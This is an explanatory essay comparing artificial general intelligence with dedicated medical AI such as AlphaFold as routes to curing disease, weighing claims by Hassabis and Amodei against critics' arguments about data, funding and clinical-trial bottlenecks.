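# General AI or dedicated medical AI as the route to curing disease

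## What are the two routes, and how did the dispute arise?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps researchers look for new medicines, and the companies that build the most advanced systems have promised a cure for cancer and sometimes an end to all disease. People who share that hope disagree about what sort of AI to use. Supporters of the general route want to build a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability and then apply it to medicine. Supporters of the dedicated route want to use AI for particular biological and medical tasks, together with better data and better trials, without building the all-round machine. The dispute is also about safety, because many people, including some who are trying to build such a machine, think it could do enormous harm.

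### What counts as general, and what as dedicated

The general route is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, across fields. A further stage is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which nobody has built. Whether anyone has built AGI, or soon will, depends partly on how it is defined. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, uses a demanding definition. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives his definition as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and the only working example he accepts so far is the human brain. He suggests testing a system by training it only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general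 relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the systems of the time would clearly fail.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the term "AGI" is poorly defined and would prefer people to agree that the field has already passed AGI and is moving toward superintelligence. When the interviewer in CMSWire put this to Hassabis, he answered "absolutely not" and objected to AGI becoming a marketing term.

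Today's general-purpose models are trained on broad data and can do many tasks, but they fall short of AGI. Google's Gemini, for example, can summarise a document or help with brainstorming, and a version for hard reasoning has reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Dedicated medical AI does one biological or medical job. The best-known example is AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, which only predicts the structure of proteins. Hassabis explained to the video interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds.

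Many systems fall between AlphaFold and an imagined AGI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, was very narrow. Grandmasters and programmers had written its chess knowledge into it, and it could not have played even tic-tac-toe. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games, though its makers also built in a few facts about the board. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself. In about 17 rounds of retraining, it went from random moves to playing better than the world champion, at chess as well as at Go. Gemini handles language and much of what people use language to describe. Each of these systems is broader than the one before, and it is hard to say where "dedicated" stops and "general" begins.

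AI systems differ in capability as well as breadth. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has no skill outside its games, so a system can be extremely capable without being broad. Broad systems can have uneven abilities. Hassabis complained in early 2026 that models able to solve Olympiad problems could still get elementary maths wrong if someone posed the question slightly differently. Systems also differ in how much they do on their own. A scientist gives AlphaFold a sequence, gets back a shape and decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent carries out a whole task and chooses the steps. When Hassabis told Abram he feared AI might go off the rails, he meant agents that become steadily more capable and autonomous.

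The term "general AI" combines breadth, autonomy and capability, which need not occur together. Anyone who says that AGI will find cures, or fears that it will do harm, should say which of these properties would be responsible. Proposals for "tool AI", which would keep AI under human direction and limit its autonomy, its breadth or both, assume that AI can have some of these properties without the others.

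Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind and that Hassabis also runs, shows that the boundary between the two routes is blurred. It wants to link several systems on the scale of AlphaFold, so that one predicts a protein's shape while others propose a chemical compound, estimate how tightly it will bind, and check it against the other 20,000 or so proteins in the human body. The combined system would be much broader than AlphaFold, but it is best classed as part of the dedicated route because it would still only design drugs.

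### How a medicine comes about

Either kind of AI might speed up parts of drug development. Researchers begin by choosing a target, usually a protein whose effect they want to block or strengthen. The protein they choose may turn out to have little to do with what makes people ill.

They then look for a candidate, a compound that attaches to the right part of the target strongly enough to have an effect. It should not attach to other proteins, because that can cause side effects. Chemists have mostly done this search in the laboratory. Isomorphic plans to do nearly all of it on computers, changing the compound repeatedly, and to use the laboratory only to check the final proposals.

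Animal tests come next. Simulated molecules and cells in a dish don't show how organs act on one another, which is central to many diseases. The AI publication Transformer gives the example of breast cancer, in which tumour cells send signals through the blood to other organs before any cell has spread there.

If the animals come to no serious harm, the candidate is tested in people. Phase 1 trials test safety, phase 2 trials test whether the drug works and at what dose, and phase 3 trials test whether the benefit holds in larger groups. The developer then submits the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

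Hassabis told Abram that all this takes about ten years on average and that only about 10% of drugs get through all the clinical stages. On *60 Minutes*, he said a single drug takes "10 years and billions of dollars", according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. These are round numbers averaged over very different diseases, and Hassabis's company offers a solution to the problem they describe, but they give the right sense of scale.

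The 10% is the product of the pass rates at the separate phases, so a candidate can have fair odds at each phase and poor odds overall. If the three phases were equally hard, each would pass about 46% of the drugs that reached it, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.1. Of 100 drugs that entered phase 1, 46 would go on to phase 2, about 22 would reach phase 3, and 10 would pass all three. Real phases are not equally hard, and late failures waste more, because a drug that fails in phase 3 has used up years of work and the time of many more patients than one that fails in a small phase 1 trial.

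AI might improve two separate things here, and public claims tend to conflate them. One is speed. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), Hassabis hopes this will happen within a couple of years, but discovery comes before the trials. Even if discovery took an afternoon, the trials would still have to run, and some are slow because of what they measure. A trial that measures whether patients stay in complete remission for five years has to follow them for five years.

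The other is the pass rate. If better candidates meant that 20% passed clinical trials instead of 10%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before to arrive. A claim that AI will make drug development "ten times better" could mean either of these, and they imply different expectations about when patients will benefit.

### From a business plan to an argument

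Both sides of the dispute can quote Hassabis. McDowell (2026) presents a conversation at Stanford in which he recalls the two-step plan that he and his co-founders pitched to DeepMind's investors in 2010: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The investors were confused. He says he meant it literally, with "solve intelligence" meaning building AGI and "everything else" meaning chiefly science and medicine. This is the general route, and the company stuck to it. The Times Magazine was still quoting the same mission when it profiled Hassabis at 42, several years after Google bought DeepMind.

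DeepMind's declared aim was AGI, but soon after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 it started work on AlphaFold, which became the best-known success of dedicated medical AI. Supporters of the general route can say that work towards AGI produced AlphaFold, though supporters of the dedicated route are also right that it didn't need AGI.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the industry centred its work and its promises on general-purpose models. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying that AI might compress 100 years of medical progress into ten, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024). In September 2025 Altman suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer.

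Hassabis went beyond cancer, saying in the *60 Minutes* interview of April 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. It is unclear how firmly he holds this. His own post about the interview, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, speaks of AI helping to "perhaps one day even solve all disease", without giving a date. A year later Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*, introduced him as believing that AI will help cure every disease within a decade, but those are the interviewer's words. It seems fairest to treat the decade as a hope rather than a forecast he would defend in detail.

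In the meantime Hassabis had begun to say that he would have preferred a different order of events. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, reported from an interview with *The Guardian* that he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and apply it to things like curing cancer. In April 2026 Abram read the remark back to him, including the wish to have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". He stood by it and elaborated. Scientists would have built AGI slowly, he said, in a joint effort like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. That might have taken a decade or two longer, but specialised systems such as AlphaFold could have delivered cures and new materials along the way. He gave much the same account at Stanford, with a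 delay of perhaps ten years.

This position is weaker than it sounds when critics of AGI quote it. Hassabis still wants AGI to be built, but later and with more care, and he expects specialised systems to borrow from general research. He describes AlphaFold itself as a "specialized hybrid system" that uses many ideas from general-purpose ones. He also sees benefits in what happened instead, such as faster progress and the discovery of flaws when millions of people try a system. And he does not think that one laboratory can go back. Language turned out to be easier for machines than he had expected, chatbots made money, and companies and countries now race each other in what he calls a prisoners' dilemma, where anyone who slows down for safety gives rivals an advantage. Still, it is striking that Hassabis, who had the two-step plan, now says that the first step could have waited while work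 on medicine went ahead.

By the summer of 2026, AI leaders who had promised cures were themselves impatient for results. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and that the field should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and do it. Amodei was blunter in a long post on X on 15 August. He denied that AI leaders' warnings were the main cause of the public's bad opinion of AI, and blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments. Willison (2026) quotes him conceding that the promise to cure cancer has become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people find it deceptive. Amodei added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that "we haven't yet delivered ...".

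The record supports him. Transformer noted in the same month that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, although investors and companies had put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024.

Amodei's answer to the criticism is to deliver results, so his admission shouldn't be read as a concession to the dedicated route. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he said that Anthropic was doing more in biology and medicine and that he already saw "early glimmers" of what could be incredible results. The lack of cures doesn't refute the general route, since its supporters have always said that the big gains would come after AGI. But it does mean that the case for this route depends on a prediction about a machine that, at least by Hassabis's definition, does not exist yet. The dedicated route has produced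 AlphaFold, but so far it has no cure of its own on the market.

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she "will wait a little longer for a cure" if the delay lets people approach the new technology more carefully. She prefers this slower path even though she accepts that it may not cure cancer sooner.

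Her choice separates two questions that arguments about AI and disease often confuse. The first is which route would cure more disease sooner if everything goes well. The second is which route is better after accounting for the dangers of each. A person can consistently answer "general" to the first and "dedicated" to the second.

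## Why might general AI be the most efficient way to cure disease?

Supporters of the general route claim that AGI is the most efficient way to find cures, though few claim it is the only way. They argue that, for the same money and time, a general intelligence applied to biology would cure more diseases than medical systems that people build one by one. Their argument has four premises.

1. A shortage of research talent limits how fast people discover cures.
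2. AGI would supply research talent in enormous quantities.
3. One general system could work on thousands of diseases.
4. People who want the system for other purposes would pay for most of it.

If all four premises hold, reaching AGI should yield more cures per dollar and per year than separate medical systems would. Someone can accept the two premises about talent, and so believe that AGI would cure a great many diseases, but still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on how much money and time the alternatives would take.

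### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, argues in detail that medicine is short of intelligence. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote employee does, work alone on a task for hours or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment or the people who run it. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most definitions of AGI require much less. Because powerful AI combines breadth, autonomy and capability, we can't infer from his predictions what a system with only one of these would achieve.

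To work out what such a country could do, Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something adds. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, another pilot adds nothing. Amodei wants people to ask how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon.

Several factors other than intelligence can limit the pace of research. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be lacking. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. Laws and ethics restrict what anyone may do to people, and the laws of physics limit what is possible. In biology, Amodei thinks the main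 obstacles are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that laws and ethics become a constraint at the clinical trial stage.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing a test in cultured cells that replaces one in live animals. He disagrees with biologists who say that AI can analyse their data but can't improve it. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people to run them as a professor directs graduate students, and invents new ways of measuring things.

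His estimate of the speed-up starts from his view that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually new techniques for measuring or altering living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, which lets researchers edit chosen genes in living organisms. Another example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of the body and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

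His evidence is that very few people make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little money, so big budgets don't seem to explain their success. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

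This evidence is suggestive, but it can be read in other ways. Scientists who have made one great discovery tend to get better laboratories and more students, which makes a second discovery more likely regardless of their talent. Someone in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out from everything else that was odd about bacteria, so the long wait for it may have been harder to avoid than it looks now. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work the scientific community failed to support for years. The talent already existed in that case, so more geniuses would have helped only if someone had listened to them. If scrappy projects produce the breakthroughs, funders could back more of them today, with human scientists.

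At ten major discoveries a year instead of one, 50 to 100 of them would take 5 to 10 years instead of 50 to 100. For this to produce the compressed century, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, the rest of biology has to speed up too. Amodei says that everything else mostly follows from the big discoveries. If he is wrong, and the big discoveries supply only half of all progress while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast. A decade would then bring about 55 years of progress instead of 100, which is still enormous. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the tenfold figure, which Amodei describes as his guess.

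In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea that it could deliver 1,000 years in 5 to 10. These views are compatible because each line of research needs a minimum number of experiments in sequence, and each experiment takes time. This limits how soon the first results can arrive, but not how many can arrive together, since thousands of lines of research can run in parallel.

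By the end of this period, Amodei expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, cures for most genetic and mental illness, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for these predictions and that the details will almost certainly prove wrong. For cancer, he cites a decades-long fall in death rates of about 2% a year and infers that ordinary science would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would be 36% of its original level after 50 years and 13% after 100. Amodei thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible, but that would take nearly 150 years at the same pace, so his hope for cancer goes somewhat beyond a compressed century.

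Amodei concedes that rare and difficult cancers may persist, existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse, and drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals may go on evolving. Nobody could confirm within ten years that lifespans had doubled. In 2024 he was fairly relaxed about clinical trials, because he blamed much of their slowness on drugs that barely work and thought a really effective one could get through in about a year. Two years later he was more worried. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he puts the typical time in the regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it.

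Some online commenters thought Amodei's essay was far too timid. They said it describes AIs a little smarter than the best humans and hardly considers that these would go on to build much smarter ones. In a footnote, Amodei does expect that to happen, but he thinks it will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would still limit the pace of progress. One commenter replied that AI would bring many times more intellectual labour to a problem than civilisation has ever spent on one, so nobody can be confident that those factors are unavoidable. Others distrusted the essay as selective messaging from the head of a company that sells AI. His commercial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to give them more weight than his confidence.

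### Hundreds of millions of researchers

A tenfold speed-up is small compared with the increase in researchers that some people expect. In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper took seriously the objection that people with terminal illnesses can't wait for a moratorium on AI to end. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that good enough medical technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, but once AI could do everything they do, there might be hundreds of millions, and better ones. Piper argued that anyone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore see a good chance of one within years of such AI.

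A commenter objected that returns would diminish, because the number of researchers is often not what holds medicine back. Another replied that the gain could still be huge. If AGI came in 2035 and trials and manufacturing then took several years, a cure might arrive in 2040 instead of 2200.

Piper's conclusion holds even if the returns from adding researchers diminish quite severely. Suppose that a thousand times as many researchers speed the work up only by the square root of a thousand, or about 32 times. The 165 years of work between 2035 and 2200 would then take a little over five years. The conclusion would not hold if a step took decades however many researchers there were, so a lot depends on how many such steps medicine has.

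Piper nevertheless wants AI development to slow down. Her grandparents are in their nineties, and she thinks faster AI might be their best chance of living beyond the next few years, but she finds the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe too high. One commenter, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, came to the same view.

People expect so many artificial researchers so quickly because of the difference in growth rates. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. An invented example with much slower AI growth shows the effect. If humans supply 100 units of research, growing 4% a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year, the total goes from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and about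 1,112 after three. AI adds little until its output nears the human total, and a year later it does about 90% of the research.

On this basis the paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But it lists drug development among the areas where slow or expensive experiments would make progress less explosive. So even if you accept the argument, it is weaker for medicine than for mathematics.

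Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is more guarded, stating that AGI "will provide significant benefits while posing significant risks". The paper is about safety, and its extended abstract asserts the benefits without arguing for them, but some of its background assumptions support the premise about quantity. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at the human level, and they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They write that simply automating human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. An AI might also connect directly to a system such as AlphaFold, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's.

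### One system or a thousand?

A plentiful supply of artificial researchers could still be a poor bargain if it cost too much. The case for a bargain is that a general system spreads its cost over many diseases. Suppose the system costs F, and that curing N diseases separately would take N programmes at a cost of c each. The general system is cheaper when

F < N × c

Suppose, for illustration, that a general system costs $500 billion (F) however many diseases it is used on, and that a separate programme for each disease costs $1 billion (c). The two routes cost the same at 500 diseases. For 1,000 diseases, the separate programmes cost $1 trillion and the general system costs half as much. For 300 diseases, the general system costs $200 billion more.

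This leaves out the cost of adapting a general system to each disease and testing the resulting drugs in people. Suppose adaptation costs $0.2 billion per disease, and trials cost $1 billion per disease whichever kind of AI found the drug. For 1,000 diseases, the general route then costs 500 + 200 + 1,000 = $1,700 billion, and the dedicated route costs 1,000 + 1,000 = $2,000 billion. This reduces the saving from 50% to 15%. The choice of AI matters less when trials make up a larger share of the cost.

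But a single dedicated medical AI tool can serve many diseases. Researchers can use AlphaFold, for example, for any disease that involves proteins. If 20 such tools provided most of the benefit at $5 billion each, they would cost $100 billion, compared with $500 billion for a general system. N should therefore count the separate tools that medicine needs, which may be far fewer than the number of diseases.

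Supporters of the general route can reply that somebody has to invent the tools. Amodei's list of what AI might discover in biology starts with better computational tools like AlphaFold, which a general system would help people make. On this view, AGI would do the work of the people who build such tools, and the tools would still exist. That is a reasonable reply, but the argument then depends again on whether a shortage of those people is slowing medical progress.

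Spending $500 billion might also fail to produce AGI, whereas twenty separate tools would probably not all fail. If the chance of producing AGI is only 50%, the break-even point in the simple example doubles to 1,000 diseases, assuming c includes the cost of failed programmes.

The general route can still cost less after these corrections if medical users don't have to pay all of F. If they pay 5% of the $500 billion, their share is $25 billion, which is less than the 20 tools would cost. This saving depends on whether there are other customers to pay the remaining $475 billion.

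### Who pays for it

They do exist, and they support spending on a scale that medical research has never had. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026 at $720–740 billion, mostly in data centres and their chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies. The difference between the upper figures matches the $88.1 billion that SpaceX plans to invest, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language article that relays the *Financial Times*.

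The table compares the four companies' plans with some of the money available for medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the US. The figure for private investment comes from Transformer.

| Money | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 1 year |
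| NIH budget | a little under $50 billion a year | about 25 days |
| Private investment in AI for the life sciences, 2020–2024 | more than $70 billion over five years | about 35 days |
| Isomorphic Labs' fundraising, 2026 | $2.1 billion | about 1 day |

The four companies' capital spending buys buildings and equipment, much of it for ordinary cloud customers, search and advertising rather than AGI. The NIH budget pays for salaries and laboratories, including a lot of basic research that nobody expects to cure anything soon. The table therefore exaggerates the gap between spending on AGI and spending on cures. But even if only a tenth of the companies' investment served AGI, that would be about $73 billion a year, more than the whole NIH budget.

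Other uses of general AI pay for part of its development. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and that Amazon's rose by 39% to $46 billion. However, Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning they spent more on operations and investment than they took in. Finance.ua puts their combined shortfall at $45.2 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion.

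So customers pay part of the bill, and investors pay the rest, hoping that customers will cover it later. Investors were getting nervous in late October 2026, when the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. If the funding runs out before anyone builds AGI, medical researchers will have to do without it or find another way to pay for it.

### What an extra dollar would change

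If investors stay calm and companies build AGI with commercial money, medicine gets a powerful research tool for a small share of what it cost to build. The average cost of a cure, which is total medical spending divided by the number of cures, could then be very low. But a donor who wants to fund cures needs to know the marginal cost, which is the cost of getting one more cure than would have come anyway.

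The basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable to Amodei because "powerful market forces" are behind them. He gives this as a reason he talks mostly about risks, where effort can change more. By the same reasoning, a philanthropist who cares about disease could leave AGI to the market.

A $1 billion donation would add about 12 hours' worth of spending to annual investment of $730 billion. If it brought AGI forward by 12 hours, and AGI eventually prevented nearly all of the 150,000 deaths a day in Piper's essay, the donation would avert up to 75,000 deaths at roughly $13,000 each. This holds even if cures come years after AGI, because they would also arrive 12 hours sooner. So the donation's tiny share of total investment doesn't by itself show that it would achieve little.

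The assumption that another $1 billion would buy another 12 hours is doubtful. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft has just cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Google has more demand for its data centres than it can meet. When companies are waiting for equipment, extra money mostly adds to the orders waiting to be filled, or replaces money that an investor would have put in. The real gain might be minutes or nothing. The calculation also assumes that AGI arrives safely and works as a doctor would wish.

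In medicine, the same $1 billion is about 2% of the NIH budget and nearly half of what Isomorphic Labs raised. It could pay for data that companies won't collect because their rivals would benefit too, or for trials of drugs whose patents have expired. These are reasons to expect a larger effect, though they don't measure one. A badly chosen dataset could also be useless.

Amodei's air force analogy supports the same conclusion. If someone else will soon provide unlimited free pilots, a person who wants a stronger air force should buy planes. In medicine, the planes are good data and quick trials. AGI would make them more valuable, and doctors could use them even if AGI never came. Someone who believes everything in *Machines of Loving Grace* could therefore still conclude that money for cures should go to data and trials.

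Supporters of general AI have a good answer to the suggestion that technology companies' budgets be spent on hospitals instead. Nobody can move $700 billion from data centres into medical research, because investors provided it expecting returns from cloud services, advertising and software. No one is offering even a tenth of that sum for dedicated medical AI. Supporters can therefore argue that the realistic choice is between a general system that markets will pay for and a medical programme that stays small.

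This reply makes cures a by-product of AGI, though, and by-products go to people who can pay for them. One of Piper's commenters pointed out that many of the world's worst diseases already have cures, but the people who have those diseases can't pay for them. Amodei is more hopeful, since medicines generally do reach patients once they exist, but he accepts that eradicating infectious disease everywhere also depends on poverty and inequality. The reply also gives the NIH and medical charities no reason to move money towards AGI, because their money is already for health and the market is funding AGI without it.

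Unlike a donor, a government deciding whether to let AGI go ahead, or how fast, affects the whole investment. It therefore has to consider all the cures and all the harm that AGI might bring, not only the cost per cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs longer lives against the risk of extinction in a 2026 paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom and Amodei both favour speed without asking for the consent of the people who would bear that risk.

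## How far is a lack of intelligence what holds cures back?

Emilia Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, disputes the premise of those who favour general AI that medicine is short of research talent. She is a physician who has run clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, and she now directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. She reports that the five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was 20% around 2011 and 21.9% 14 years later. She thinks medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can supply with laboratories, tissue samples and patients, so a datacentre full of AI geniuses would have to wait for the same resources.

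Some of her evidence for this is weak. She cites estimates that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed flat. But doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, and understanding of disease doesn't grow that fast, so the estimates must mostly reflect the volume of papers and data. If scientists can't keep up with that volume, that is a reason to want more intelligence.

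In a summary of the essay, Javorsky also calls cancer mortality largely flat, whereas Amodei cites a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. They may be using different measures, because the number of deaths can hold steady while the rate falls if the population grows and ages. The rate is the fairer test of medicine, although a decline in smoking lowers it too.

### Too few measurements

Javorsky's argument from biology is better. Human biology evolved, and nobody has a list of its rules, whereas chess has complete rules and a clear result to every game, and physicists have equations they can compute from. Simulating the body from the physics of its atoms is hopeless, because by her estimate simulating one person for one week would take the age of the universe, even on chips that covered the Earth. She concludes that biological truth cannot be computed and "can only be measured".

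AI can predict biology that it can't derive from rules, but it depends on measurements. AlphaFold, for example, found patterns in protein structures that scientists had already measured. Doctors, too, often use treatments without knowing how they work. A commenter on *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* who works on cancer biology points out that thalidomide and its successors helped patients with lymphoma and myeloma for years before anyone understood how.

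For cancer, many of those measurements don't exist. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, according to Transformer, and the cells within one tumour can carry different mutations. The "Hallmarks of Cancer", a standard list of features that cancers share, grew from 6 entries in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. A doctor can take a biopsy to learn why a tumour stopped responding to a drug, but measuring what is in a cell kills it. Researchers see a few cells at one moment, when they need to watch the whole population evolve.

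Javorsky said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast that the US has no shared national collection of the genetic data and scans that clinics already gather. Hospitals designed their electronic records around billing. By her figures, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI that learns from published papers also learns their mistakes. She also said that 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people.

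Researchers who are more hopeful about AI have similar complaints. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says that his field has "piles and piles of data" but doesn't know how to clean and categorise it, or whether anyone can. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, wants to know what makes primates live longer, but nobody can measure primate lifespans quickly or in bulk.

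The last obstacle Javorsky names is money. Doctors rightly hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, but this means it sells very little. Companies have therefore abandoned antibiotics that did well in trials. Her example of an AI discovery is halicin, an antibiotic she describes as validated in 2020, which patients still can't get. Money may well be the reason, but a candidate found in 2020 could easily still be in trials in 2026 even with generous funding.

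### Waiting time and the number of drugs

Suppose that a drug takes 5 years of discovery and animal work, 6 years of trials in people and 1 year of review, which makes 12 years. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls to

0.5 + 6 + 1 = 7.5 years

A tenfold speed-up in discovery cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5, so the drug arrives 1.6 times as fast. If discovery took no time, the total would be 7 years and the drug would arrive about 1.7 times as fast, so speeding up discovery more than tenfold adds very little.

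Trials may take longer than six years. In testimony to the US Senate, Schiller gives an average of 9 years from the start of phase 1 to the application for approval. If trials take 9 years, the tenfold speed-up cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5, which is only 1.4 times faster.

Now suppose that AI doesn't speed up development but designs better drugs, so that 30% of the candidates that enter trials succeed instead of 10%. If 100 candidates enter trials each year, 30 drugs a year come out instead of 10, but each still takes 12 years.

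| Change | Wait for one drug | New drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 10 |
| Discovery and animal work ten times as fast | 7.5 years | 10 |
| Success rate of 30% instead of 10% | 12 years | 30 |
| Both | 7.5 years | 30 |

In an interview, Amodei guessed that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trials. Improving a drug's odds, she says, doesn't make it quicker to recruit patients or satisfy the regulator, and doesn't make side effects appear sooner.

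She is right about any single drug, but patients are waiting for the first drug that works, and a higher success rate brings that forward without speeding up any trial. Suppose companies test five candidates for a disease at once, and a round of trials and review takes 7 years. At a 10% success rate, the chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. At 30%, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If companies start another round whenever all five fail, the average wait from the start of the first round falls by about half, from about 17 years to a little over 8.

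These figures assume that the candidates fail independently. If all five target the same wrong protein, they will all fail, and choosing the right protein then matters far more than having many candidates.

Good candidates also need someone to pay for their trials, and Teslo's example of osteoporosis shows that a high success rate isn't always enough to attract investors. Researchers can test drugs for this bone disease in rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To see enough fractures to show that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. The cost of trials may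 not be the only reason for the lack of candidates, because cheap older drugs also make a new one less profitable.

### What a smarter system could change

Supporters of the general route can reply that Javorsky and Teslo underestimate what intelligence can do. A reader commenting at Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objects that Teslo has today's drug-design software in mind and Amodei doesn't. The reader argues that an AGI would need no more data than human researchers do, and that it might find much faster ways of getting more, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. If it could test cures a hundred times as fast as clinical trials do, and be 99% certain that the results would hold in people, the trials might take only a couple of years. The reader cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who discovered no drugs but helped to invent the computers that drug researchers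 now use.

I find the von Neumann example persuasive about methods, but the 99% is harder to come by.

An AI system can show that its predictions hold in people only by correctly predicting the results of many human trials. If it predicted success for 300 drugs and all 300 succeeded, that would give about 95% confidence that its error rate for such predictions was below 1%. Those trials could run in parallel, but each would take as long as trials do now. Trials could be shortened only after that, unless the system explained a disease so well that regulators trusted it sooner.

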